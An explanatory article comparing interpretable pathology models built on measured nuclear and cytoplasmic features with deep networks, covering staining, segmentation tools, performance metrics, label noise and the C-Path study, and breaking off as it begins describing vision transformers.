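# The accuracy cost of interpretable models in pathology: measured cell features compared with deep networks

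## How a diagnosis is read from cells, and the two ways to automate it

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from samples of the body. A scan or physical examination may raise a suspicion of cancer, and a pathologist usually confirms it or rules it out by looking at cells under a microscope. Since scanners for whole glass slides appeared, around 1999, researchers have written programs to analyze the slides. Some programs measure features of the cells, much like those a pathologist would describe, and use the measurements to reach an answer in steps that a person can check. Others, called deep networks, learn from the pixels what to look for, and nobody can directly read the reasons for their answers. Deep networks often score higher, but by varying amounts, and doctors, regulators and engineers disagree about how much that difference matters.

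### Tissue, loose cells and scanned slides

Histology is the study of tissue in thin slices. A laboratory fixes the sample in formalin, embeds it in wax, slices it and dyes the slices. *Correlation analysis between vaginal microecology and high-risk human papillomavirus* describes a protocol for cervical biopsies in which the slices are 4 to 5 micrometres thick and spend about five minutes in haematoxylin and two in eosin. Haematoxylin binds to DNA and turns nuclei purplish blue. Eosin turns the cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) and the surrounding fibres pink. Together, the two dyes (H&E) are the standard stain of histology. A slice preserves the arrangement of the tissue, so a reader can see whether glands have kept their form and whether tumour cells have crossed a boundary. But many nuclei are thicker than the slice, so the reader often sees only part of a nucleus.

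Cytology examines loose cells. The review *Recent Application of Artificial Intelligence in Non-Gynecological Cancer Cytopathology* divides it by how the cells are collected. Exfoliative cytology uses cells from sputum, urine, airway washings or the fluid around the lungs. In aspiration cytology, a fine needle draws cells from a lump in an organ such as the thyroid, breast or pancreas. The usual stains are the Papanicolaou stain, also used for cervical smears, and, often for needle samples, the May–Grünwald–Giemsa stain. Cells on a cytology slide are mostly whole, which suits measurement, but the slide doesn't show how they were arranged in the tissue.

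A scanner photographs the slide in small tiles, stitches them together and stores the image at several magnifications so that a viewer can zoom in and out. Müller and Hansen (2026) report in *Digital Pathology in Dermatology* that scanners usually work at 20× or 40× and take from several minutes to more than ten minutes per slide. At 40×, the three scanners used for *The PAR dataset*, a collection of prostate biopsies, recorded between 0.22 and 0.26 micrometres per pixel. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a nucleus 8 micrometres across spans 32 pixels, and a piece of tissue 15 millimetres square takes up 3.6 billion pixels. The same nucleus covers about 40% more pixels on the finest scanner than on the coarsest, so a program that measures area must convert pixels to micrometres first.

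Scanning itself seems to reduce diagnostic accuracy very little. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Bera, Schalper and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues in which 16 pathologists diagnosed specimens from 1,992 patients. Their diagnoses differed seriously from the reference diagnosis in 4.9% of cases on screen and 4.6% under the microscope.

### What a pathologist looks for in a cell

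Cancer changes the nucleus in ways visible under an ordinary microscope. Tumour cells often have extra chromosomes, differently packed DNA and a slack or folded nuclear envelope, and *Nuclear Envelope Integrity in Health and Disease* links the large, irregular nuclei of cancer to these changes. Pathologists therefore look at how large the nuclei are, how much their size varies and whether their outlines are smooth or notched. They check whether the chromatin (DNA and its packing proteins) is spread evenly or gathered in dark clumps. Crowding also matters, especially when neighbouring nuclei press one another out of shape ("moulding"). Pathologists assess the cytoplasm mainly by the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio, which, despite its name, usually means the share of the whole cell that the nucleus fills.

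These signs differ in how much they help with diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)* compared the appearance of 260 thyroid samples, all from a category that cytologists regard as indeterminate, with the diagnosis later made on tissue. Crowded or overlapping nuclei multiplied the odds of cancer by 6.2, irregular outlines by 2.8 and cleared chromatin by 2.6. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the signs reliably (the range for crowding is 1.4 to 27.1). Enlarged nuclei, a textbook sign of malignancy, did not reliably help, probably because 239 of the 260 samples had them.

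Professional bodies have turned such signs into written criteria. For urine, the Paris System names four: the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio (with cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.7), dark staining of the nucleus, an irregular nuclear membrane and clumped chromatin. Wang, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Agreement for High-Grade Urothelial Cell Carcinoma in Atypical Urine Cytology*, showed ten atypical cases to 137 cytologists in Taiwan and asked them to judge each criterion. Agreement was poor on all four, though least poor on the ratio, the only numerical criterion. Even then, participants tended to overestimate the ratio. For one cell with a true ratio of 0.39, measured with image software, only 14.6% of participants placed it below 0.5, and most put it between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten difficult cases with two photographs each are a harsh test, far from daily practice, but the results still make a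 fair argument for letting a computer do the measuring.

### Two ways to automate the reading

In the older method, people decide in advance what the computer should measure. A program traces the outline of each nucleus or cell (segmentation) and computes hand-crafted features from the outlines: area, roundness, texture, spacing, and the share of the cell that the nucleus fills. A simple statistical model then uses these numbers to make a diagnosis. Bera and colleagues cite a program by Osareh and colleagues that separated benign from malignant breast lumps using ten cell features chosen by an expert breast pathologist. Because the features are fixed beforehand, such a model can learn from fairly few cases. But devising the features takes specialists a lot of time, and features made for one tissue may not work for another. For example, a measure of gland shape is useless in a tumour without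 glands. If the final model is simple enough, it is interpretable in the sense that a person can follow how the measurements lead to the diagnosis.

A deep network receives the pixels and a label for each image, such as "benign" or "malignant", and adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Without being given a definition of a nucleus, it may come to respond to nuclear size or to some tissue pattern that pathologists have never named. This freedom is the main reason to expect higher accuracy from it. In 2019 Bera and colleagues named two drawbacks of deep networks: they need large, well-labelled collections, and they are opaque. Pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained mostly on unlabelled slides and then reused for many tasks, have since eased the first problem. The second remains, because a network represents an image as a long list of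 numbers with no preset meanings. The two methods also overlap, since a neural network now usually does the segmentation on which the hand-crafted features depend.

### Measuring performance

Suppose that a program reads 100 invented cases, of which 10 are cancer according to the reference diagnosis.

| | Reference: cancer | Reference: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: cancer | 8 | 9 | 17 |
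| Program: benign | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program labels diseased, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it labels correctly, here 89 of 100, or 89%.

A program that ignored the slides and called every case benign would be right 90 times in 100. Its accuracy would be one point higher than the real program's, yet it would miss every cancer. When one class dominates, accuracy mostly reflects performance on that class, so a study that reports only accuracy gives very little information. Positive calls are also less reliable when a disease is rare. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if 1% of patients have the disease, only about 8% of the positive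 calls made by a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are correct.

Most programs produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a case is called cancer. A lower cut-off finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without requiring a single cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cases in the table form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the program gave only its yes-or-no verdicts, it would rank 648 pairs correctly (8 × 81), tie on 234 and reverse 18, for an AUC of (648 + 117) / 900 = 0.85. The program that calls everything benign ties on all 900 and gets 0.5. An AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, and it does not measure how a program performs at the one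 cut-off that a hospital adopts.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement two readers would reach by chance, given how often each says "cancer", then kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e). In the table, p is 0.89 and e is 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, so kappa is 0.126 / 0.236, or 0.53. For the program that always outputs "benign", kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. Researchers often translate the values into words. On the scale in *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, for example, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Wang and colleagues used a scale with different boundaries, so it is safer to rely on the numbers than on the words.

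### The reference diagnosis is a judgement too

All of these measures compare the program with a reference diagnosis, which in pathology is usually another person's reading of the slide. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked three specialists to agree on a diagnosis for each of 240 breast biopsies, then had 115 practising pathologists in eight US states read 60 of them each. The pathologists' readings matched the specialists' diagnosis 75.3% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but do not amount to cancer. Before conferring, the three specialists had been unanimous on 180 of the 240 biopsies. The study deliberately included many borderline cases and supplied only one slide for each, so 75% is not the rate of agreement in everyday work. The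 difference between categories is a more reliable finding than the overall rate, with pathologists agreeing more often about the extremes than about the diagnoses in between.

Experienced pathologists also disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight experts with a median of 34 years in practice read 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. Kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, the early form that screening is meant to catch. For 72 lesions, or one in eleven, no diagnosis won five votes, so the most experienced member alone decided the collection's reference diagnosis. The panel also overturned 14.9% of the hospitals' original diagnoses, and many training collections consist of hospital diagnoses.

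Disagreement among experts limits the accuracy that another expert can be expected to reach. In Elangovan and colleagues' model, if a share *q* of experts choose the majority label, another expert of the same kind will match it with probability *q*, so the expected accuracy is also *q*. An expert's chance of getting at least 80 of 100 cases "right" is under two in 100,000 at *q* = 0.6 and 99% at *q* = 0.9. This limit applies to a reader whose labels vary as the panel's do. A program trained on majority votes might exceed it by learning the panel's habits, but its score would then measure conformity to the panel as much as skill. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly argues that 94% accuracy against expert labels in bone marrow cell counting does not mean that the program matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

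For a comparison of two methods the more troubling effect is that noisy labels shrink the difference between them. Suppose that the reference is wrong in 10% of cases, at random, and that two programs are truly right 95% and 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Their measured accuracies will be 86% and 82%, since a program also scores a point whenever it and the reference make the same mistake. A gap of five points has become four. If the reference is wrong 30% of the time, only two points remain. Elangovan and colleagues saw something similar in chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. On the question of whether a tube or other device was present, three further radiologists beat the AI models by more than 22 points where the five were nearly unanimous. Where the five split three to two, the models came out slightly ahead. (The points are on the F1 scale, which combines sensitivity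 with the share of alarms that are correct.)

Errors need not be random, though. If the program and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, the program's score is too high, and a deep network that has learned one hospital's habits could gain more from this than a model confined to measured features. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, prefers the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" for such reasons. The study compared the fixed output of a nucleus-detecting network with the marks of five readers, who had marked nuclei first without computer suggestions and later with them. Average agreement with the network was 54.7% both times, but in 19.6% of the paired judgements the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it. Nearly equal numbers switched each way, so the average did not reveal these changes. The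 data come from only five slides, but they concern the detection of nuclei, a step on which measured features depend.

### The question and its main answers

Does following a program's reasoning cost correct diagnoses, and if it does, is the price worth paying?

Interpretable models can perform worse than deep networks. In *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026), the best model built on hand-crafted features reached an AUC of 0.728 at recognising altered connective tissue around tumours, compared with 0.85 for a deep network.

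Another view is that the cost is small and depends on the network chosen for comparison. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) found that 54 countable cell features predicted molecular traits of breast tumours with rank correlations within 0.043 to 0.085 of a foundation model's. On one trait, the features appeared to predict better than the network until the researchers switched to a better network.

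A third approach combines the two. *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) argues that measured tissue structure and learned features can complement each other.

Opinions differ on what makes a tool trustworthy, and so on whether interpretability would justify a loss of accuracy. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, report that 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Critics cited by Bera and colleagues object that a model should not need a second model to explain it. Innani and colleagues do not think an explanation is always necessary, but they expect it to matter most in early adoption, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review.

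## Diagnosis from measured nuclei and cytoplasm

After outlining and measuring the cells, a program must reduce the measurements to a manageable set of numbers per patient, select the useful ones, and combine them into a diagnosis. Böhland, Tharun and colleagues (2021) followed this sequence in *Machine learning methods for automated classification of tumors with papillary thyroid carcinoma-like nuclei* to decide whether a thyroid tumour has the enlarged, pale, irregular nuclei typical of papillary carcinoma. Their program is a good example because they describe nearly every step.

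### Outlining the nuclei

Older software finds nuclei by their darkness relative to their surroundings. It sets a brightness cut-off and then applies a watershed algorithm, which treats the image as a landscape, floods it from a marker inside each nucleus and draws a border wherever two floods meet. Uneven staining makes the cut-off unreliable, and a clump of touching nuclei may get only one marker, so the software treats it as a single nucleus. Deep networks trained on outlined nuclei have largely replaced this method.

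*HoVer-Net* (Graham, Vu and colleagues, 2018) separates clumped nuclei using a network with three outputs. The first labels each pixel as nucleus or background. The second estimates the pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of its nucleus, on a scale from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. Where two nuclei touch side by side, the horizontal value jumps from near 1 at the right edge of the left nucleus to near −1 at the left edge of the right one. The program uses these jumps to place the watershed's markers and borders. The third output assigns a cell type to each pixel, and the nucleus takes the type that most of its pixels have.

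StarDist, the other widely used tool, predicts whole shapes. For every pixel inside a nucleus, its network estimates the distance to the edge in 32 evenly spaced directions, and joining the 32 end points gives a polygon (Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues, 2018, *Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons*). Each nucleus produces hundreds of nearly identical polygons, so the program keeps the one with the highest score, usually from a pixel near the centre, and deletes those that overlap it heavily. The method can only draw shapes whose whole edge is visible from one point inside. Most nuclei meet that condition, but *LSP-DETR* (2026) warns that the method may fail for strongly concave, fragmented or very irregular nuclei, and irregularity is one of the signs of cancer that the program is supposed to measure.

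Researchers judge an outline by its overlap with a reference outline: the area that the two share, divided by the area that either covers (intersection over union, or IoU). Graham and colleagues count a nucleus as found if the overlap exceeds 0.5, and split the result into two scores:

- detection quality = TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN), where TP is the number of nuclei found, FP the number of false finds and FN the number missed
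- segmentation quality = the average overlap of the nuclei found

On bowel cancer slides, HoVer-Net reached a detection quality of 0.70 and a segmentation quality of 0.78. At an overlap of 0.78, the measured area is 22% too small if the program's outline lies wholly inside the true one, and 28% too large if it wholly encloses the true one. An outline of the right size in slightly the wrong place can have the same overlap and no error in area. StarDist's score falls steeply as the required overlap rises. On fluorescence images of nuclei, Schmidt and colleagues divided correct finds by the sum of correct finds, false finds and misses, and obtained 0.86 at a required overlap of 0.5, 0.59 at 0.75 and 0.12 at 0.9.

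Unfamiliar tissue mainly affects whether the program finds nuclei. Graham and colleagues trained HoVer-Net on breast, prostate, kidney and liver tissue from one public archive. Detection quality was 0.77 on new images from that archive and 0.74 on breast tissue from another hospital. It fell to 0.53 on bowel tissue from a third source, while segmentation quality stayed at 0.76. The bowel slides combined a new organ, a new hospital and many difficult areas, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

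Newer networks have improved at identifying cell types more than at outlining cells. In *Towards comprehensive cellular characterisation of H&E slides*, Adjadj, Bannier and colleagues (2025) put pathology foundation models inside a segmentation network. The best compact model's average score for recognising cell types was 36.5% higher than that of a general-purpose network of the same class. Segmentation quality hardly differed between models, at about 0.80. Another network drew the reference outlines by expanding dots placed by pathologists, so the 0.80 partly measures agreement between two programs. Newer networks can also be faster. *HoverFast* (2024), a smaller network trained to imitate HoVer-Net, cut the time per slide from about two hours to six minutes.

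### Measuring each nucleus

Böhland and colleagues compute 36 features per nucleus, of which 23 describe colour and texture, four describe shape and nine describe spacing. The table lists the most common features of this kind and the pathologist's criterion that each one represents. The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the outline.

| Feature | Formula | Reading | Pathologist's criterion |
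|---|---|---|---|
| Area, A | pixels inside the outline × area of one pixel | size | enlarged nucleus |
| Perimeter, P | length of the outline | grows with size and with notches | size, irregular outline |
| Circularity | 4πA / P² | 1 for a circle, lower if long or jagged | loss of round shape |
| Eccentricity | √(1 − b²/a²), with a and b half the long and short axes of a fitted ellipse | 0 for a circle, near 1 for a spindle | elongated nucleus |
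| Solidity | A / area of the convex hull | 1 without dents, lower with notches | folded or notched membrane |
| Nucleus-to-cell ratio | A / area of the whole cell | share of the cell that the nucleus fills | nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio |
| Co-occurrence contrast | Σ p(i, j) × (i − j)² | how sharply nearby pixels differ | coarse or clumped chromatin |
| Centre-to-border ratio | mean brightness of the centre / mean brightness of the border | above 1 for a pale centre and dark rim | cleared chromatin, chromatin pushed to the membrane |
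| Neighbour count | number of other nuclei within a set radius | higher in dense tissue | crowding |

The texture feature is calculated from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records how often a pixel of brightness i has a neighbour of brightness j, as a share p(i, j) of all neighbouring pairs. If a strip of four dark pixels (0) and four light pixels (1) alternates between dark and light, all seven neighbouring pairs differ, and the contrast, which here equals the share of pairs that differ, is 1. If the four dark pixels come first, only one pair in seven differs and the contrast is 0.14. Both strips have the same average brightness and spread, so only the matrix distinguishes fine speckling from a clump. Coarse clumps lower the contrast between adjacent pixels but raise it between pixels further apart, so the result depends on the distance chosen.

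For chromatin clearing, Böhland and colleagues divide each nucleus into a centre, a middle and a border of equal area and calculate the colour ratios between them. A centre with a brightness of 180 and a border with 120 give a ratio of 1.5, as in a pale nucleus with a dark rim. For crowding, they first compute an average nuclear radius,

r = (1/n) × Σ √(A_k / π),

where n is the number of nuclei in the image and A_k the area of nucleus k. They then count neighbours within 3, 5, 7, 9, 15, 20, 25 and 30 times r, because they did not know in advance which distance would matter. Tying the distance to nuclear size makes the count independent of magnification. *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* instead links any two nuclei less than 40 pixels apart, and a fixed number of pixels covers about twice as much tissue at 20× as at 40×.

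Some features do not correspond to a single diagnostic criterion. Böhland and colleagues point out that a texture feature can reflect membrane irregularities as well as chromatin, and perimeter depends on both size and shape.

An oval nucleus of 12 by 8 micrometres, in a cell with an area of 200 square micrometres, has semi-axes a = 6 and b = 4 micrometres.

- Area = π × 6 × 4 = 75.4 square micrometres, or about 1,200 pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel.
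- Eccentricity = √(1 − 16/36) = 0.745.
- Nucleus-to-cell ratio = 75.4 / 200 = 0.377.

A smooth oval nucleus with an area of 75.4 square micrometres and a perimeter of about 31.7 micrometres has a circularity of 4π × 75.4 / 31.7² = 0.94. Its solidity is 1 because it has no dents. When a shape becomes mildly oval, eccentricity rises quickly while circularity barely falls, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

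### From thousands of cells to one patient

Each diagnosis applies to a whole patient, but the features are measured on individual nuclei, and each of the two thyroid collections contains more than 700,000 of them. Böhland and colleagues therefore summarize each feature by its mean and standard deviation across a patient's nuclei, which turns 36 features per nucleus into 72 numbers per patient. They concede that this may lose useful information.

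Variation in nuclear size is a sign of malignancy, and the standard deviation measures it directly. In Haghofer, Parlak and colleagues' (2024) *Nuclear pleomorphism in canine cutaneous mast cell tumors*, eleven veterinary pathologists rated this variation by eye and agreed poorly (kappa 0.226). The standard deviation of nuclear area predicted which dogs would die of the tumour with an AUC of 0.84 when a pathologist outlined at least 100 nuclei by hand, and 0.94 when an algorithm did the outlining. The result supports measuring the variation, but it doesn't show that the algorithm draws better outlines than a pathologist, because the uncertainty ranges overlap with 96 dogs and the algorithm measured far more nuclei per tumour.

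Tumours with very different nuclei can have the same mean and standard deviation of nuclear area. In one hypothetical tumour, 90% of nuclei have an area of 45 square micrometres and 10% have an area of 95. In another, half have an area of 35 and half 65. Both tumours have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, but only the first contains giant nuclei. Haghofer and colleagues also calculated the 90th percentile, the average of the largest tenth, the share of nuclei above a fixed size and the skewness (lopsidedness) of the distribution, all of which would distinguish the two tumours.

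Even with these additions, the summaries lose information. Summarizing each feature separately discards which values occurred together, so a tumour with large irregular nuclei and small smooth ones can have the same summary as a tumour with large smooth nuclei and small irregular ones. The summaries also discard where the nuclei are. Thyroid pathologists describe a "sprinkling sign", in which suspicious nuclei are scattered unevenly through a nodule, and averaging over the nodule dilutes them. Averages may also differ too little between diseases to determine a diagnosis. In *When artificial intelligence falls short* (2026), a study of head and neck lymphomas, mean nuclear area was 23.8 in aggressive B-cell lymphomas and 20.6 in harmless reactive tissue, but the ranges overlapped (17.7 to 30.0 and 16.8 to 27.2).

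One remedy is to summarize each cell type separately, so that small immune cells don't pull down the average size of the tumour cells. *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers enables prediction of genome instability and prognosis* (2024) uses 30 numbers per cell type. Another remedy is to add more statistics. In *LymphoML*, Shankar, Yang and colleagues (2023) use means, standard deviations, skewness, kurtosis (the weight of the extremes) and percentiles, which gives 1,595 numbers per patient. But when there are more numbers than patients, some will separate the diagnoses by chance.

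### Choosing features and scoring them

Böhland and colleagues tested two ways of shortening the list of features. A filter scores each feature on its own by how strongly it is associated with the diagnosis. Sequential forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy when combined with those already chosen. L1 regularization, a third method common elsewhere, selects features during training. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

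The best models for the two thyroid collections each used 22 features. Mean solidity ranked first in one collection, and the standard deviation of the perimeter ranked first in the other. The top five features in each collection included a measure of nuclear size and a measure of the contrast between the nucleus's border and its interior, but the two lists shared no exact statistic, and neither included a measure of crowding. The kind of feature seems more stable across the two collections than the exact statistic.

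Böhland and colleagues used nested cross-validation to tune the internal settings of six kinds of classifier. In this method, researchers split the patients into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. They tune the settings using further splits within the four, so the test patients do not influence the tuning. However, Böhland and colleagues compared the classifiers, selection methods and preprocessing outside these further splits, which they acknowledge could bias the result.

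Logistic regression is the easiest of the six classifiers to read. Each feature has a weight, and the model adds up the products. Suppose that a model for single cells has these invented weights:

z = −7 + 0.04 × area + 1 × eccentricity + 6 × nucleus-to-cell ratio

The probability of malignancy is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For the example cell, z = −7 + 3.016 + 0.745 + 2.262 = −0.977, and the probability is 27%.

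The separate terms are useful mainly for comparing one cell with another, since no nucleus has an area of zero. An ordinary cell with an area of 50, an eccentricity of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.25 would score −2.9, which is a 5% probability of malignancy. The example cell scores about 1.9 higher. Its larger nucleus accounts for 1.02 of the difference, its higher ratio for 0.76 and its longer shape for 0.15, so a pathologist who doubts the result can check the nuclear outline first. Raising the ratio by 0.1 adds 0.6 to z and multiplies the odds of malignancy by 1.8 if nothing else changes. But when a nucleus grows inside a cell of fixed size, the area and ratio terms both increase.

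Böhland and colleagues got their best results from support vector machines, and Shankar and colleagues used a large set of decision trees. Both kinds of model are harder to understand than a weighted sum, and whether they still count as interpretable is a separate question.

### Why the cytoplasm is harder

Measuring the nucleus-to-cell ratio requires an outline of the whole cell, which often isn't visible in H&E-stained tissue. The blue nucleus stands out, but the cytoplasm of neighbouring cells and the fibres between them are similar shades of pink. The cells also press against each other, and the membrane between them may be invisible. Cytoplasm varies greatly in shape between cell types, according to the review *Systematic evaluation of computational methods for cell segmentation*. In *Cyto R-CNN and CytoNuke Dataset*, Raufeisen, Xie and colleagues (2024) outlined 3,991 tumour nuclei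 by hand in head and neck cancer but only 2,607 whole cells, because they couldn't see where the other cells ended.

Many programs avoid the problem by growing the nucleus outward by a fixed distance until it meets a neighbour. QuPath, a popular program for slide analysis, grows it by 5 micrometres by default. *CellPlex* (2026) uses 2 micrometres to read protein levels around each nucleus. Growing the example nucleus by 2 micrometres gives a cell of 151 square micrometres and a ratio of 0.50. Growing it by 5 gives 313 square micrometres and a ratio of 0.24. The true ratio was 0.38. With the invented weights above, the probability of malignancy becomes 44% or 14% instead of 27%. More seriously, in open tissue, where no neighbour stops the growth, the estimated cell depends only on the nucleus, so the ratio contains no information about the cytoplasm.

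Raufeisen and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their network, Cyto R-CNN, starts from the nucleus, doubles the box around it and traces the cell inside that box. They compared it with other tools by average precision, which penalizes both missed and false cells. They also compared 17 measured features with the same features from hand-drawn outlines, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

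| Whole cells | QuPath, default settings | StarDist plus growth | Cyto R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision at overlap 0.5 | 11.1% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Average precision at overlap 0.75 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| D, area | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| D, circularity | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| D, nucleus-to-cell ratio | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| D, mean eosin intensity | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Even the best tool rarely traced a cell closely. Cyto R-CNN's average precision at an overlap of 0.75 was 42.5% for nuclei, nearly four times its figure for cells. Tracing errors affected average colour much less than shape, because a misplaced edge only slightly changes a mean over hundreds of pixels. QuPath's good result on the ratio is suspect, because its default settings traced almost no cell correctly. Its ratios had about the right distribution presumably because errors in the nucleus and in the cell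 partly cancelled out. D compares populations, so a low value does not mean that the ratio of any particular cell is right.

*PRISM* (2026), a method for leukaemia cells in blood, samples colour and texture in two rings around the nucleus instead of tracing the cell membrane. The rings' widths depend on the size of the nucleus, and a rough cell boundary keeps them from extending outside the cell. These measurements describe the cytoplasm's appearance but cannot give a reliable ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm.

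### How an error in the outline spreads

Every measurement made after segmentation depends on the outline. If a program draws the example nucleus one pixel too wide all round, its area rises by 11%, and with two pixels by 22%. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025), which concerns a different kind of microscope, reports that simulated two-pixel errors changed area and circularity by less than 5% but texture features by more than 15%. An outline two pixels too wide all round keeps the area error below 5% only if the nucleus is at least 160 pixels across, and the example nucleus is 48 by 32. The warning about texture still applies, because the same outline would make more than half of the "border" zone used to measure chromatin clearing cytoplasm.

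Merged nuclei cause larger errors. If two round nuclei of equal size touch and receive one outline, the outlined shape has twice the area of either nucleus and a solidity of 2π / (π + 4) = 0.88. Haghofer and colleagues count a nucleus as indented below 0.913, so the pair would pass for one large, indented nucleus, which is a suspicious finding even though neither nucleus is suspicious by itself. In *Automated Nuclear Morphometry*, a study of lung cancer in dogs, Glahn, Haghofer and colleagues (2024) name such merging as the main fault to correct in their algorithm. Even pathologists sometimes cannot tell what the right outline is. *LSP-DETR* shows pairs of nuclei for which two pathologists agreed that they could not tell whether the nuclei touched or overlapped.

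To exclude merged nuclei, Böhland and colleagues delete every nucleus whose area is more than twice the median for its image. They also delete those below half the median, which are mostly nuclei that the slice cut near their edge. But Glahn and colleagues use twice the median area as one of their thresholds for an abnormally large nucleus, so the upper limit also removes some of the cells that most concern a pathologist.

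Averaging over many thousands of nuclei reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *LSP-DETR* gives the example of lymphocytes, which segmentation programs merge more often than tumour cells because they are small and tightly packed. If a region holds 100 tumour nuclei and 100 lymphocytes, and the program merges 40 of the lymphocytes into 20 pairs, the measured tumour share rises from 50% to 56%. *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics* (2026) likewise describes how segmentation errors in cell-by-cell measurements of gene activity can produce reproducible patterns that researchers mistake for biology.

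The damage to the final diagnosis may still be modest. Shankar and colleagues ran both StarDist and HoVer-Net on the same lymphoma tissue. The two sets of outlines had an average overlap of 0.76, and the best models built on them reached 64.3% and 61.5% accuracy across eight diagnoses. The uncertainty range of the first figure extends down to 55.7%, so the test can't show that one tool is better, but a large difference in accuracy between them is unlikely. The two tools may also share errors that this comparison can't detect.

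### From early morphometry to C-Path

Measuring cells grew out of grading them by eye. In 1928 Patey and Scarff showed that three visible features of breast cancer could sort patients into groups with different survival. The features were how far the cancer still forms tubes, how abnormal its nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. Pathologists still grade breast cancer by a refined version of this scheme. Early morphometry measured a few such features, mostly nuclear size, colour and texture, and relied on skilled people to outline the nuclei. Outlining nuclei is slow, and the pathologist in Haghofer and colleagues' study needed an average of 17.5 minutes for about 100 of them. The Wisconsin breast dataset and the first automated Pap smear readers, which both dealt with single cells, belong to this early period.

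In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) measured 6,642 features per image instead of a short list. Their program, C-Path, divides an image into small patches of uniform appearance ("superpixels") and finds the nuclei within them. A classifier trained on patches that a pathologist had labelled then separates the epithelium, where the cancer arises, from the stroma, the supporting tissue around it. The classifier labelled 89% of new patches correctly. C-Path then measures objects in each compartment and the relations between them, such as the average distance from an epithelial nucleus to a stromal one. L1-regularized logistic regression selects from these features to predict whether the patient will survive five years, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis.

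The researchers trained C-Path on 248 patients from Amsterdam and tested it on 286 from Vancouver. In both groups, patients it rated high-risk died sooner, even after adjustment for age, lymph nodes, tumour size and grade. Eleven features had reliably non-zero weights, and three of them described the stroma, which standard grading ignores. Among the Vancouver patients, a model with only those three predicted survival about as well as one with all eleven. Nobody had listed these stromal patterns as criteria beforehand, so the result is a good argument for measuring more features than pathologists ask for.

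C-Path also shows how heavily a long series of measurements depends on its early steps. When Beck and colleagues trained the epithelium–stroma classifier on Amsterdam images alone, the final model was no longer a statistically significant predictor of survival in Vancouver. They suggest labelling 50 to 60 images from each new hospital, which would take a pathologist about an hour. The results also depend on which tissue is sampled. Each image covered a disc of tissue only 0.6 millimetres across, and among 190 patients with two discs, C-Path assigned both discs to the same risk group for only 69%.

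Some later systems have returned to shorter lists of features. *HistoAtlas* (2026) describes each slide with 38 named features, of which 18 concern the spatial arrangement of the tissue and eight concern the nuclei. Seven of the features are ratios that became extreme when the denominator was close to zero, so the researchers capped the outlying values.

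## Diagnosis from deep networks

A deep network replaces measurements such as nuclear area and solidity with an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. It computes each embedding from a patch of the slide, often 224 pixels square. A much smaller model then turns the embeddings into a diagnosis.

### From pixels to an embedding

Most current pathology networks are vision transformers. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. A typical one cuts a patch of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. At 0.5 micrometres per pixel, each square is 8 micrometres wide, about the width of a small nucleus. The network computes weighted sums of each square's colour values to produce a token, which is a list of 384 numbers in the smallest common version. It also adds a class token, which belongs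 to no square and collects information from all of them.

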